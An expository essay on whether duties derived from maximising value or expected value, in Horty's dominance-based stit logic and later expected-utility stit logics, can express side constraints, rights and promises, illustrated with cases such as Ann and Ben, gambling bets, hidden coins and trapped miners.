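# Can duties derived from maximising expected value express side constraints, rights and promises?

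## The question and the ideas it needs

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Some deontic logicians derive obligations from values. They assign a number to each possible course of events, identify the agent's best available choices, and hold that the agent ought to do whatever all of those choices guarantee. John Horty gave such a definition in stit logic (short for "seeing to it that"), a logic of what agents guarantee by choosing. Act-consequentialism is a closely related idea in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes it as the view that an act is right when no available alternative has an outcome that ranks higher. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the pleasure and pain in them, is the standard example.

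Many ordinary duties do not look like duties to maximise expected value. A person who keeps a promise is not usually trying to increase the number of kept promises in the world, and someone who respects a stranger's right not to be struck is not trying to reduce the number of assaults. It is an open question whether a logic or theory that starts from values can express such duties, or only something that resembles them.

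### One killing against two

Suppose Walt is about to kill two innocent people. Ann can stop him only by killing Ben, who is also innocent and threatens nobody. All three potential victims have the same amount to lose, and Ann's choice will have no further effects.

If Ann's duty is to keep the number of killings as low as possible, she must kill Ben, because killing him results in one killing and refusing results in two. Many people think that she must not kill him. They can accept that two killings are worse than one and still deny that this permits Ann to kill Ben.

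Robert Nozick gave this kind of prohibition its usual name, "side constraint", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations of that same constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates it with a slightly larger case, in which killing one person would prevent three killings. Nozick holds that the agent still may not kill. An agent who refuses does not violate the constraint, even though someone else then violates it three times and killing the one person would have meant only one violation.

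Nozick contrasted this with what he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Someone who thinks utilitarianism goes wrong only because it counts happiness and leaves out rights might add rights to the goal, and aim to minimise the total of rights violations, weighted by their seriousness. Nozick pointed out that this doesn't fix the original problem. If punishing a man known to be innocent would calm a mob that is about to burn and kill its way through part of a town, the new goal favours punishing him.

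The two views use the same information in a different order. Let V(a) be the weighted total of violations that will occur if the agent does a. A utilitarian of rights compares V(a) across all available acts and picks the act with the lowest total. Someone who accepts a side constraint first rules out every act that would itself violate the constraint, and considers goals only when choosing among the remaining acts. In Ann's case, V(kill) = 1 and V(refuse) = 2, but someone who accepts the constraint has already ruled out killing and so never compares the two values.

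Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, defines constraints in a way that fits the verdict but does not yet explain it. A moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it prohibits an agent from performing such an act even to prevent two or more others from each performing a morally comparable one. The words "morally comparable" keep utilitarianism from counting as a view with constraints. Utilitarians forbid a person to fail to maximise utility, even when the failure would stop two other people from failing. But that can happen only if the one failure loses more utility than the other two combined, so the acts are not comparable. Portmore reserves the term "side constraint" for one account of why constraints hold, on which they are outright limits on the pursuit of ends.

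Constraints of this sort are agent-relative, which means they give different agents different aims. An agent-neutral rule gives all agents the same aim. "Do not kill innocent people" gives Ann the aim that Ann does not kill and Walt the aim that Walt does not kill. "Minimise the killing of innocent people" gives them both the same aim, and Ann can serve it by killing Ben. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, credits the terms and this way of explaining them to Derek Parfit, who coined them in 1979; Thomas Nagel had drawn a similar distinction between kinds of reasons in 1970. The following pairs are adapted from Hammerton's list.

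| Agent-relative | Agent-neutral |
|---|---|
| Each agent must not kill innocent people | Each agent must minimise killings of innocent people |
| Each agent must care for her own children | Each agent must ensure that parents care for their children |
| Each agent must minimise her own violations of the rule against killing | Each agent must minimise everyone's violations of that rule |

The last row is easy to misread, because a rule to minimise one's own violations is agent-relative but is not a side constraint. If Ann knows she will kill two people tomorrow unless she kills Ben today, a duty to minimise her own killings requires her to kill Ben. A side constraint forbids it because, as Portmore notes, such a constraint holds even when breaking it would minimise the agent's own forbidden acts. Giving each agent a separate aim is therefore a step towards a side constraint, but may not be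 enough to produce one.

### Outcomes, and what happens when they are uncertain

Philosophers now commonly use the word "outcome" to mean everything that would be the case if the agent performed an act, including the act itself, its motive, and whether it broke a promise. The objection that consequentialists look only at what follows from an act, while the wrong in killing Ben lies in the act itself, depends on a narrower use of the word, for what an act causes later on. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, treats an outcome as an entire possible world. Stit logicians can do something similar, because they assign values to histories, each of which is one complete course of events. A logician can give a history a low value because Ann kills Ben in it.

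The broad sense lets values reflect more than happiness, but it does not by itself produce a constraint. Suppose every killing of an innocent person lowers the value of a history by 10, simply because it is a killing. The history in which Ann kills Ben then has a value of −10, and the one in which she refuses has a value of −20, so she should still kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about promises with the example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. However bad a broken promise is in itself, two are worse than one, other things being equal.

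Some philosophers who want to keep the constraint hold that it can be built into the way outcomes are valued, typically by giving each agent her own ranking of outcomes, so that the best outcome by Ann's ranking is one in which she does not kill. Others follow Nozick and hold that constraints are separate limits on the pursuit of value, so that Ann may not kill Ben however outcomes are ranked.

So far Ann has known exactly what each choice would lead to, which real agents seldom do. If Walt might lose his nerve, refusing does not have one settled outcome but a range of possible ones, each with a probability. The usual way to compare choices in that position is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Let the chance that Walt goes through with both killings be 0.4, and the chance that he kills nobody be 0.6. Then, with values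 as before:

- Kill Ben: 1 × (−10) = −10
- Refuse: 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 0 = −8

Refusing has the higher expected value, so someone who maximises expected value agrees here with someone who accepts the side constraint. They agree only because the chance that Walt goes ahead is below one half. If it rises to 0.6, the expected value of refusing drops to −12, and maximising expected value requires Ann to kill Ben. The side constraint forbids killing Ben whatever the chance, since Walt's resolve has no bearing on whether Ann would be killing an innocent person.

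The probabilities can be of different kinds. Decision theorists often mean the agent's own degrees of belief. Brown connects these with "subjective" rightness, as opposed to the "objective" rightness that depends on how things would in fact turn out. Portmore works mainly with objective probabilities, which are chances that would be the same even for someone who knew everything. Ann may therefore be blameless given her own estimate of Walt but still mistaken given the true chance.

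### What it takes to capture a duty

People who ask whether values can capture a duty may be asking whether values can give the same verdicts, the same logical behaviour or the same explanation. The answer may well differ among these, because success with one does not guarantee success with the others.

Two theories give matching verdicts when they agree about which acts are right and wrong in every possible case. Brown calls such theories "deontically equivalent". This is a demanding standard for any particular set of numbers. Suppose Ann's ranking counts a killing of her own as −25 and a killing by anyone else as −10. She will refuse to kill one person to stop others from killing two, because −20 is better than −25. But she will kill one to stop others from killing three, because −25 is better than −30. A prohibition without exceptions forbids that killing too, so this ranking does not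 match it.

If the only requirement is that some function or other should fit, the standard becomes very easy to meet. Nozick (1968), in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, showed how with a two-valued function. Take any moral theory T, as complicated as you like, and define

f(A) = 1 if A is permissible according to T, and f(A) = 0 if it is not.

A person who always picks an act with the highest available value of f will do only what T permits, provided that T permits something. If T forbids every available act, they all score 0 and so all count as maximal, even though T permits none of them. Nozick called such a function gimmicky. It adds nothing to the theory, because nobody can work out the value of f for an act without first consulting T. Aristotle asked whether there is one thing for the sake of which people do everything. Nozick compared the use of f to answering "yes, utility",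 when utility is only a number constructed from people's existing preferences.

Logical behaviour concerns what follows from a duty and whom the duty is to. "Ann must not kill Ben" should not imply that Ann must see to it that nobody kills Ben. It may not even imply that she must see to it that she herself does not kill him. A well-known formal treatment of moral rules by David McNaughton and Piers Rawling rewrites "each agent must not kill" as "each agent must ensure that she does not kill". Hammerton objects that these are different requirements, and describes a would-be assassin, Lee, who fires at a president and misses because the president turns his head. Lee has not killed anyone, but he did not ensure that he would not. The difference matters for stit logic, in which an agent sees to something only if the agent's choice guarantees it in every history that the choice leaves open. Firing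 left open histories in which the president died. Lee therefore kept the duty not to kill the president but broke the duty to see to it that he did not kill him, and a logic that can state only the second, stronger duty cannot express the first.

Duties can also be owed to a particular person. If Ann kills Ben, she wrongs Ben as well as acting wrongly. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* explains that when you owe someone a duty, that person holds a claim-right against you, and you wrong them if you fail in the duty. The holder of a right also has powers that bystanders lack. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its entry on Nozick, everyone has a right not to be struck on the nose, and a boxer waives it by agreeing to a match. Nobody else could waive it for her. A formula of the form "Ann ought to see to it that A" specifies Ann and what she ought to bring about, but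 not the person she owes it to, so two duties could have identical verdicts and still differ in whom they are owed to.

A derivation could reproduce both the verdicts and the inferences and still give the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a believer who thinks that lying is wrong because God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can copy each of the believer's verdicts by ranking any outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below any in which she does not. But the believer thinks a lie is wrong because God forbids it, while the consequentialist thinks it is wrong because its outcome ranks lower. The dispute over constraints has the same form. According to Portmore, consequentialists first settle what ends an agent should have and then infer how she should act, whereas on the side-constraint view she should have the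 end of never breaking a promise simply because she should never break one.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants the values for. Brown deliberately sets explanation aside and treats consequentialism as a claim only about verdicts, to give those who would rewrite other theories in its terms the best possible chance. The philosopher Seth Lazar rewrites his non-consequentialist theory as a ranking so that he can use decision theory to work out its verdicts when information is imperfect. He can accept a ranking that obscures why an act is wrong, because he can still turn to the original theory for the explanation.

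## How Horty's logic derives duties from dominance

In 1996 Horty published a definition of what an agent ought to do, which he developed at length in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). He built it on the stit logic of Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, which describes agents acting in a world whose future is open. Horty wanted to derive agents' duties from the values of histories, but agents cannot choose which history occurs, and the most obvious way to do this fails.

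### Moments, histories and choices

A stit model begins with a tree of moments. Each moment has only one past but may have several possible futures. A history is a complete path through the tree. Many histories can pass through the same moment, so a sentence about the future may be true in one and false in another. Logicians therefore evaluate sentences at a moment and a history together.

At each moment, every agent has a range of choices, each of which is a set of histories passing through that moment. An agent's choices partition these histories, so each history belongs to exactly one choice. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, points out that a partition rules out an empty choice, one with no possible outcome. When Ann chooses, she excludes every history outside the chosen set but does not select among those inside it. If she tosses a coin, she leaves open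 a history in which it lands heads and another in which it lands tails.

The choices of different agents must also be independent, meaning that any combination of one choice from each agent must have at least one history in common. If Ann can turn left or right while Walt can shout or stay silent, the model must contain at least one history for each of the four combinations. Walt's choice at a moment therefore cannot remove any option Ann has at that moment, though it may limit her later options, as when he locks a door today that she could otherwise have opened tomorrow. Bentzen calls the condition rather strong, but central to how stit theory treats agency.

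An agent sees to it that A, at a given moment and history, when her choice there guarantees A. Bentzen describes an agent with several options, one that leaves open two good outcomes and another that leaves open one good outcome and one bad one. She sees to it that something good happens if she takes the first option, but not if she takes the second, even if by luck the good outcome comes about.

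This is the simpler of two common versions of the operator, and the one Horty used for duties. It has the odd result that everyone sees to it that there is air in the room, because there is air in every history. A stricter "deliberative" version avoids this by requiring that A could have been false.

### Best histories and the gambling case

Horty added a value function, which assigns one number to each history, and left its interpretation open. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, quotes Horty's suggestions that the number might be the agents' total utility, their average utility, or a figure that takes account of how utility is distributed. Each history has the same value for every agent. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) states that this value applies to the whole group and does not represent any one agent's preferences.

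The obvious way to derive duties from these values is to start with what ought to be the case. If there are finitely many histories, it ought to be that A when A is true in all the best histories through the moment. "Ann ought to see to it that A" then means "it ought to be that Ann sees to it that A". Horty called this the Meinong/Chisholm analysis, after the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm.

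The analysis handles several cases that are difficult for simpler logics. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes, gives the example of Albert, an athlete. If he does his best, he will either win a medal (value 8) or perform well without winning (value 5). If he does less, the value is 2. It ought to be that Albert wins, because he wins in the best history. But he has no duty to see to it that he wins, since no choice of his guarantees it. On this analysis, he ought to do his best, which seems right.

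The same notes describe Anne, who ought to fly to her aunt, or at least call if she does not go. A single assignment of values to histories gives both duties. She flies in the best history available at the outset, and once she has stayed at home, she calls in the best history that remains.

Horty's gambling case is a counterexample to the analysis. An agent has 5 dollars and can either keep the money or bet all of it. If she bets, she ends up with 10 dollars if she wins and nothing if she loses. The value of each history is the amount of money she has at the end.

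| Choice | Values of the histories it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Gamble | 10, 0 |
| Keep the money | 5, 5 |

In the best history, worth 10, she has gambled, and she can guarantee that she gambles by doing so. The analysis therefore implies that she ought to gamble, though most people would say she has no such duty. Bartha (2002), reviewing Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* under the same title, finds it doubly strange that the result holds whatever the probabilities are. On this analysis, she ought to gamble even if her chance of winning is one in a million, and however bad the loss would be, because only the best histories count. The analysis mistakenly treats the winning history as something she can choose, when she can choose only a set of histories that also contains the losing one.

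### Comparing choices state by state

A better analysis has to rank choices. Under one cautious method, a choice is at least as good as another only if every history in the first is at least as good as every history in the second. This gives the right answer for the gambler. Because 10 is better than 5 but 0 is worse, neither choice ranks above the other, so she has no duty to gamble.

The method is too cautious for other cases. Ramírez Abarca imagines two players, Nikolai and Dolokhov, who each place a coin on a table at the same time. The house pays them according to how the coins lie:

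| | Dolokhov plays heads | Dolokhov plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai plays heads | 10 | 5 |
| Nikolai plays tails | 9 | 4 |

Heads is better for Nikolai by 1 whatever Dolokhov does. The cautious method doesn't rank heads above tails, because it compares a heads history worth 5, which depends on Dolokhov playing tails, with a tails history worth 9, which depends on his playing heads. Nikolai should instead compare his options separately under each of Dolokhov's. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning, and Ramírez Abarca traces explicit discussion of it to Leonard Savage in the 1950s.

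Horty therefore divided the possibilities into states. A state for Ann is what all the other agents jointly choose at the moment she chooses. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) justifies this on the grounds that an agent cannot influence the others' choices, so she can treat their combined choice as a fact of nature.

Sure-thing reasoning goes wrong when the agent's choice affects the states. The Ruhr notes give Horty's example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 4 to her if she has studied and 6 if she has slacked, while failing is worth 0 if she has studied and 2 if she has slacked. If passing and failing counted as states, slacking would be better in both, and it would follow that she ought to slack. But whether she passes depends partly on whether she studies. Horty's states avoid this mistake because the independence condition makes each of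 her choices compatible with every state.

Given these states, the definition takes four steps. Let V(h) be the value of history h, let K and K′ be two of the agent's choices, and let K ∩ S be the set of histories that remain when she chooses K and the others choose S.

1. K′ weakly dominates K if, in every state S, each history in K′ ∩ S has at least as high a value as each history in K ∩ S.
2. K′ strongly dominates K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
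3. A choice is optimal if no available choice strongly dominates it.
4. The agent ought to see to it that A if A is true in every history of every optimal choice.

The last step assumes that the agent has finitely many choices. Suppose she may name any whole number, and the value of the history is the number she names. Naming a higher number dominates any choice she makes, so no choice is optimal. Every sentence would then trivially count as true in all the optimal choices. Horty's general definition avoids this. The agent ought to see to it that A if, for each choice K that does not guarantee A, some choice K′ strongly dominates K and guarantees A, and every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees A. Under this definition, she has a duty to name a number above 1,000, even though there is no best number.

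In the gambling case there is only one agent, and so only one state. Neither choice dominates the other, because gambling can yield 10 or 0, while keeping the money yields 5. Both choices are therefore optimal. Since one guarantees that she gambles and the other that she does not, she has no duty either way. The answer is the same if a second agent decides how the coin falls, because gambling is better when he picks the winning side and worse when he picks the other.

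The definition has an unexpected effect on Ann's choice about killing Ben if each killing still has a value of −10 and Walt is deciding, at the moment Ann has to act, whether to attack.

| | Walt attacks | Walt gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ann kills Ben | −10 | −10 |
| Ann refuses | −20 | 0 |

Neither choice dominates, so Ann has no duty to kill Ben. But she has no duty to spare him either, whereas a side constraint would require her to. She also avoids a duty to kill him only while Walt's choice is still open. If Walt has already launched an attack that will succeed unless she acts, the second column no longer applies, so killing Ben dominates and Ann ought to kill him.

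### What the states leave out

Only the simultaneous choices of other agents count as states. If Dolokhov's coin fell by chance, there would be a single state. Playing heads could yield 10 or 5 and playing tails 9 or 4, so the duty to play heads would disappear, even though the argument for it would be just as good. Horty treated this restriction as a first approximation. He left out probabilities, which later stit logicians have added.

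Choices that other agents have already made are not states, and this can bring back a duty to gamble. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) discusses a puzzle from Horty and Eric Pacuit in which a coin has landed but is hidden. The agent gets 10 euros if she bets correctly, nothing if she bets wrongly and 5 euros if she refrains. Betting on whichever side the coin shows dominates her other options. She therefore ought to bet either way, and she can know this without knowing which bet to place.

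Ramírez Abarca shows that a well-known rescue case has the same structure. Ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and a rescuer does not know which. If she blocks the shaft they are in, she saves all ten. If she blocks the other, she saves nobody, and if she blocks neither, she saves nine. The dominance ought implies that she ought to block a shaft, because blocking the one the miners are actually in has the best result.

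Broersen and Ramírez Abarca keep Horty's operator for what an agent objectively ought to do and add a second for what she ought to do given her knowledge. The second operator compares choices across all the moments she cannot tell apart, and on that comparison the bettor has no duty to bet. Horty's dominance ought is therefore a poor guide to action for anyone who lacks relevant facts.

### The principles these duties obey

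Duties follow some rules whatever values a model contains, and one of these is agglomeration. If an agent ought to see to it that A and ought to see to it that B, then the agent ought to see to it that both are true. When the agent has finitely many choices, this holds because every optimal choice guarantees A and every one guarantees B, so every one guarantees both.

An agent also never has both a duty to see to it that A is true and a duty to see to it that A is false. If she has finitely many choices, at least one is optimal, because strong dominance has no cycles. That choice contains at least one history, and A cannot be both true and false in that history. According to Ramírez Abarca, the principle also holds under the general definition.

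An agent with infinitely many choices can face something close to a conflict. In the number-naming case, she ought not to name 7, because naming 8 is better, and the same goes for every other number. No two of these duties conflict, yet she breaks one of them whatever she does. This cannot happen with finitely many choices, because at least one of them is optimal, and an agent who makes an optimal choice fulfils all her duties.

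Finally, ought implies can. If an agent ought to see to it that A, at least one of her choices guarantees A. If she has finitely many choices, every optimal one guarantees A, and the general definition explicitly requires a choice that does. But she may not know which choice that is. Suppose the bettor with the hidden coin wins 10 if she bets correctly and nothing otherwise. She ought to win, and one of her bets guarantees that she wins, but she does not know which. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca observe that she knows she ought to win but cannot knowingly do so.

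These principles prevent promises from creating duties that conflict. Suppose Ann has promised to meet one friend at noon and another friend at noon in a different town. If each promise gave her a duty, agglomeration would give her a duty to keep both. Since ought implies can, she would have to be able to keep both, but she can't. So at most one of the promises can give her a duty, whatever values the histories have. Someone who thinks that both still bind her must give up agglomeration or the principle that ought implies can. A prohibition dilemma, in which every available act is forbidden, is also impossible when the agent has finitely many choices.

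Duties also extend to their logical consequences. If Ann ought to post a letter, she ought to see to it that she posts it or burns it, because posting it guarantees that she does one or the other. Logicians call this Ross's paradox, and Bentzen regards it as a problem for stit theory. A duty concerning A is also always a duty to guarantee A, so the operator can state only the stronger of the two duties in Hammerton's assassin case.

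Agglomeration holds for the duties of one agent but not across several agents. In an example from the Ruhr notes, two hosts are planning a party, and each can invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing. The value is 10 if they invite different guests, 2 if they both invite the same guest, and 1 or 0 if either does nothing. Each host ought to invite A or B, and as a group they ought to see to it that both guests are invited. If both hosts invite A, the group fails in its duty even though each host has done his.

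In 2004 Yuko Murakami gave a complete set of axioms for the dominance ought. Ramírez Abarca proves that an equivalent set consists of the standard principles for choices, the logical closure of duties, the principle that ought implies can, and three further principles. Under these three, whatever is already unavoidable counts as a duty, duties do not vary between histories at the same moment, and a duty that A is a duty to see to A. None of these axioms refers to values. Because they are complete, any single formula about agents' duties that is consistent with them is true in some model with a value function. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* starts with models that contain no values and shows how to transform them into utilitarian ones without changing what is true. Showing that no value function can produce some pattern of duties at a moment requires finding a principle that the pattern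 breaks. Horty's later chapter *Strategic Oughts* (2001) extends the approach to plans carried out over several moments.

### Whose values the numbers are

Bartha admired the book but objected to its single value function. Giving each history one number for all agents assumes that the welfare of society can be completely ordered and that this order matches the welfare of each individual. He argued that only a utilitarian is entitled to assume this. Contractarians, who base morality on what parties with their own interests could agree to, would need values that vary between agents or groups. They might also need a partial ordering, in which some histories can't be ranked against each other, even as equals. Horty's definition could accommodate both changes, since dominance requires only comparisons between histories. With a partial ordering, fewer choices would dominate others, so agents would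 tend to have fewer duties.

Bartha also noticed that the gambling case seems to depend on the gambler's own values. A bookmaker who takes the other side of the bet gains 5 dollars when she loses and loses 5 when she wins. If his money counts as much as hers, the total is the same in every history, so all the histories are equally good. In some of them she keeps her money, so the simpler analysis no longer implies that she ought to gamble. Bartha offered a replacement in which everyone shares the stakes: someone decides whether to allow research that may bring cheap energy or may end in nuclear disaster. The simpler analysis implies that this person ought to allow it, because the best history is one in which the research succeeds. The objection to the simpler analysis therefore still holds, but Horty's own example does not establish it for a value function that counts everyone.

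The larger complaint is that a single value function cannot represent a conflict between what is good for each agent and what is good for all, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents can each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. By her own payoffs, each agent does better to defect whatever the other does. But if the value of a history is the sum of the payoffs, each ought to cooperate, because cooperating yields 6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects.

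A single function can still give both agents a duty to defect, but only if it ranks mutual defection above mutual cooperation. If defecting is each agent's duty and the agents switch from cooperation to defection one at a time, neither switch can lower the value, and dominance guarantees that at least one of them raises it. Such a function would assign the duties that follow from each agent's own payoffs, but it would rank the history in which both get 1 above the one in which both get 3.

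## How duties are derived from expected value

Under Horty's dominance ought, the gambler with 5 dollars has no duty either to bet or to keep her money, whether her chance of doubling it is one in a million or 99 in 100. Under expected value, her duty depends on that chance. If her chance of winning is p, betting has an expected value of 10p and keeping the money has a value of 5. She ought to bet if p is above one half and keep the money if it is below. At exactly one half, the two choices have equal expected value, so she has no duty either way.

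Dominance depends only on how the value function orders the histories, so it makes no difference whether winning is worth 10 or 6, as long as it is worth more than 5. Expected value also depends on the distances between values. If winning is worth 6, she ought to bet only if her chance of winning is better than five in six. Adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, changes no duties. Other changes to the values can alter duties even if they preserve the order of the histories.

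### Expected Act Utilitarianism

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced a stit logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. The values in it can stand for anything, so despite its name, the logic does not commit anyone to utilitarianism. It keeps Horty's trees, histories and choices, and mainly adds a probability for each step from one moment to the next, given what the agent chooses. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

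The quality of a choice K, written Q(K), is its expected value. If the agent will face no later choice that affects the value, then

Q(K) = the sum, over every history h in K, of Pr(h | m) × Value(h)

where Pr(h | m) is the probability of reaching h from the present moment m by choosing K. If she will face such choices, the calculation works backwards from the last of them:

Q(K) = the sum, over every next moment m′ that K may lead to, of Pr(m′ | m) × the highest Q(K′) among her choices K′ at m′

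A choice is optimal if no available choice has a higher Q. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal choice guarantees A. Horty's definition derives duties from optimal choices in the same way, so only the test for optimality is new. At least one choice is always optimal, because the logic allows only finitely many choices at a moment and every value is a finite number.

Many of the principles that govern the dominance ought therefore still hold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove agglomeration, that ought implies can, and that no agent has both a duty to see to A and a duty to see to its opposite. So two promises that cannot both be kept still cannot both create duties. They also prove that no two agents can have directly opposed duties at the same moment. Each agent would need a choice that guaranteed success, but the independence condition requires some history to lie in both choices,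 and A cannot be both true and false in that history. For example, opposing lawyers in a case cannot each have a duty to see to it that their own client wins.

### A worked example

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the logic with an abstract example, which can be read as a story about bets. An agent can bet now on a fair coin, which gives her 10 if it lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, or she can wait. If she waits, she will then choose between a certain 7 and a bet on a biased coin, which gives her 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3.

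| Course of action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet now | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 | 7.5 |
| Wait, then take the certain sum | 1 × 7 | 7.0 |
| Wait, then bet | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 | 6.8 |

Waiting leads to a second choice, so its Q is the higher of the last two figures, 7.0. Betting immediately has a Q of 7.5, so it is the only optimal choice, and the agent ought to see to it that she bets. She has no duty to see to it that the coin lands heads, because betting leaves open a history in which it lands tails. But she ought to see to it that the chance of heads is at least 0.5. If she waits, her duties change, because the certain sum is optimal at the second moment and she then ought to take it.

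Formulas about probabilities can express duties that Horty's logic cannot. Someone who has promised to meet a friend usually cannot guarantee her own arrival, because her train may break down. But she may be able to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of arriving, and a logic with these formulas can express a duty to do that.

If the prize for winning the first bet falls from 10 to 8.8, the histories keep the same order, with values of 8.8, 8, 7, 5 and 4. But the Q of betting drops to 0.5 × 8.8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.9, which is less than the 7.0 for waiting. The agent therefore ought to wait and no longer has a duty to bet. Under the dominance ought, she has no duty to bet or to wait at either prize, because betting now may turn out better or worse than waiting.

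With the lower prize, waiting is optimal only because it lets her take the certain 7 later. But she does not yet have a duty to see to it that she takes the 7, because waiting now does not guarantee that she will. It leaves open histories in which she makes the second bet instead.

### Duties that depend on whole policies

A strategic version of the logic closes this gap by comparing policies, which specify what the agent will do at each choice. She ought to see to it that A if every optimal policy guarantees A. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, base obligations on optimal policies in this way. With a prize of 8.8, the only optimal policy is to wait and then take the certain sum, so the agent has a duty from the outset to see to it that she takes that sum.

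If the prize is 9, betting now also has an expected value of 7.0, so there are two optimal policies. She has no duty either to bet now or to wait. But neither policy includes the second bet, so she ought to see to it that she does not make that bet. Under the version that applies to one choice at a time, she has no such duty at the outset, because waiting is optimal and leaves the second bet available.

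Both versions assume that the agent will act optimally later. Suppose that, in the earlier example with the prize of 8.8, she will in fact make the second bet if she waits, although she could refrain. Waiting then has an expected value of 6.8, which is less than the 6.9 she would get by betting now. But the Q of waiting is still 7.0, because the formula uses the best of her later choices, not the one she will actually make. The formula thus gives the answer of "possibilists", who think that an agent should take the first step of the best course open to her even if she will not take the next one. "Actualists" disagree, because they think that she should take account of what she will really do.

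This affects the earlier case in which Ann will kill two people tomorrow unless she kills Ben today. Let each killing again have a value of −10. If she will still be free tomorrow to kill nobody, refusing today has a Q of 0 and killing Ben has a Q of −10. She therefore ought to refuse, as a side constraint would require. Although the same values apply to both agents, Ann treats her own future killings as avoidable in her calculation but weights Walt's by how likely he is to commit them.

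That difference is not enough to create a side constraint, even when the killings Ann would prevent are her own. Suppose she planted a bomb yesterday that will kill two people, and she can disable it only by killing Ben. Nothing she chooses later can save the two, so refusing has a Q of −20 and she ought to kill Ben.

### Duties that follow the agent's beliefs

A person who must act may not know the true probabilities. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* gives each agent her own probabilities, which represent her beliefs, and derives a further kind of duty from them. Its main example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic will kill him if he has eaten in the past eight hours. He ate a full meal an hour before he arrived, but his chart is wrong and the doctor never finds out. The values are as follows.

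| | Patient has fasted | Patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Refuse to give it | 0 | 0 |

The doctor thinks there is a 0.9 chance that her patient has fasted. Relative to her beliefs, she ought to give the anaesthetic, because doing so has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 0 for refusing. She gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies.

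The logic also includes the objective and knowledge-based oughts that Broersen and Ramírez Abarca used for the hidden coin. Because the patient has eaten, the doctor objectively ought to refuse. She has no knowledge-based duty, because for all she knows, giving the anaesthetic may be better or worse than refusing. All three results hold in the same model. The doctor breaks her objective duty by doing what her beliefs require, and *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* treats this as a good reason to excuse her for the death.

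An agent always knows what her belief-based duties are and can knowingly fulfil them. This makes them a better guide than objective duties in the case of the ten trapped miners. If the rescuer thinks each shaft equally likely to contain them, blocking either shaft saves an expected 5 miners, while blocking neither saves 9. She therefore has a belief-based duty to block neither. She would have a belief-based duty to block a shaft only if she were more than 90 per cent confident that the miners were in it.

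The doctor's duty depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. A value of −1 makes the patient's death only as bad as a successful preparation for surgery is good. If his death has a value of −10, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and she ought to refuse. Her beliefs and the ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases.

The way the logic uses her probabilities also creates a difficulty. In a variant of the example, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and refusing is worth 1 if the patient has fasted, while both are worth 0 if he has eaten. Giving it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better, so she has a knowledge-based duty to give it. Yet the belief-based ought can require her to refuse, because the formula evaluates each act using the probabilities she would have while performing it, and these may differ between the two acts. If she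 would assign fasting a probability of 0.9 when refusing but only 0.1 when giving the anaesthetic, refusing has an expected value of 0.9 and giving it has one of 0.2.

That seems the wrong basis for a duty, because the patient has already eaten or fasted and the doctor can't change that now. Her calculation treats a fixed fact as if it varied with her act, which is the reverse of the mistake in Horty's exam case. Requiring her to use the same probability of fasting for both acts would prevent the conflict.

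### Where dominance and expected value disagree

Dominance usually gives only a partial order, because it leaves many pairs of choices unranked. Expected value gives a complete order, because it assigns every choice a number and any two numbers can be compared. In the chapter *Decisions in branching time*, Bartha calls the decision theory associated with dominance relatively weak. He defines stronger oughts within Horty's framework, including some for decisions with known probabilities and others for decisions with unknown probabilities.

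The two approaches give the following duties in some simple cases. In the dominance column, Walt chooses whether to attack at the same moment as Ann makes her choice, while in the expected-value column his attack is a chance event.

| Case | Dominance ought | Expected ought |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 5, or bet it with a 0.6 chance of ending up with 10 | No duty | Bet |
| Play heads for 10 or 5, or tails for 9 or 4, against a fair coin tossed by chance | No duty | Play heads |
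| Kill Ben to stop Walt, who has a 0.4 chance of killing two people | No duty | Spare Ben |
| The same, but with a 0.6 chance | No duty | Kill Ben |
| Take 5 now, or choose later between 5 and 4 | Take 5 now | No duty |

In the second case, the other coin falls by chance. Nikolai then loses his duty to play heads under dominance, but expected value restores it, since heads is worth 7.5 and tails 6.5. Heads would still be worth 1 more than tails if the coin were biased, so Nikolai doesn't need to know its exact probabilities.

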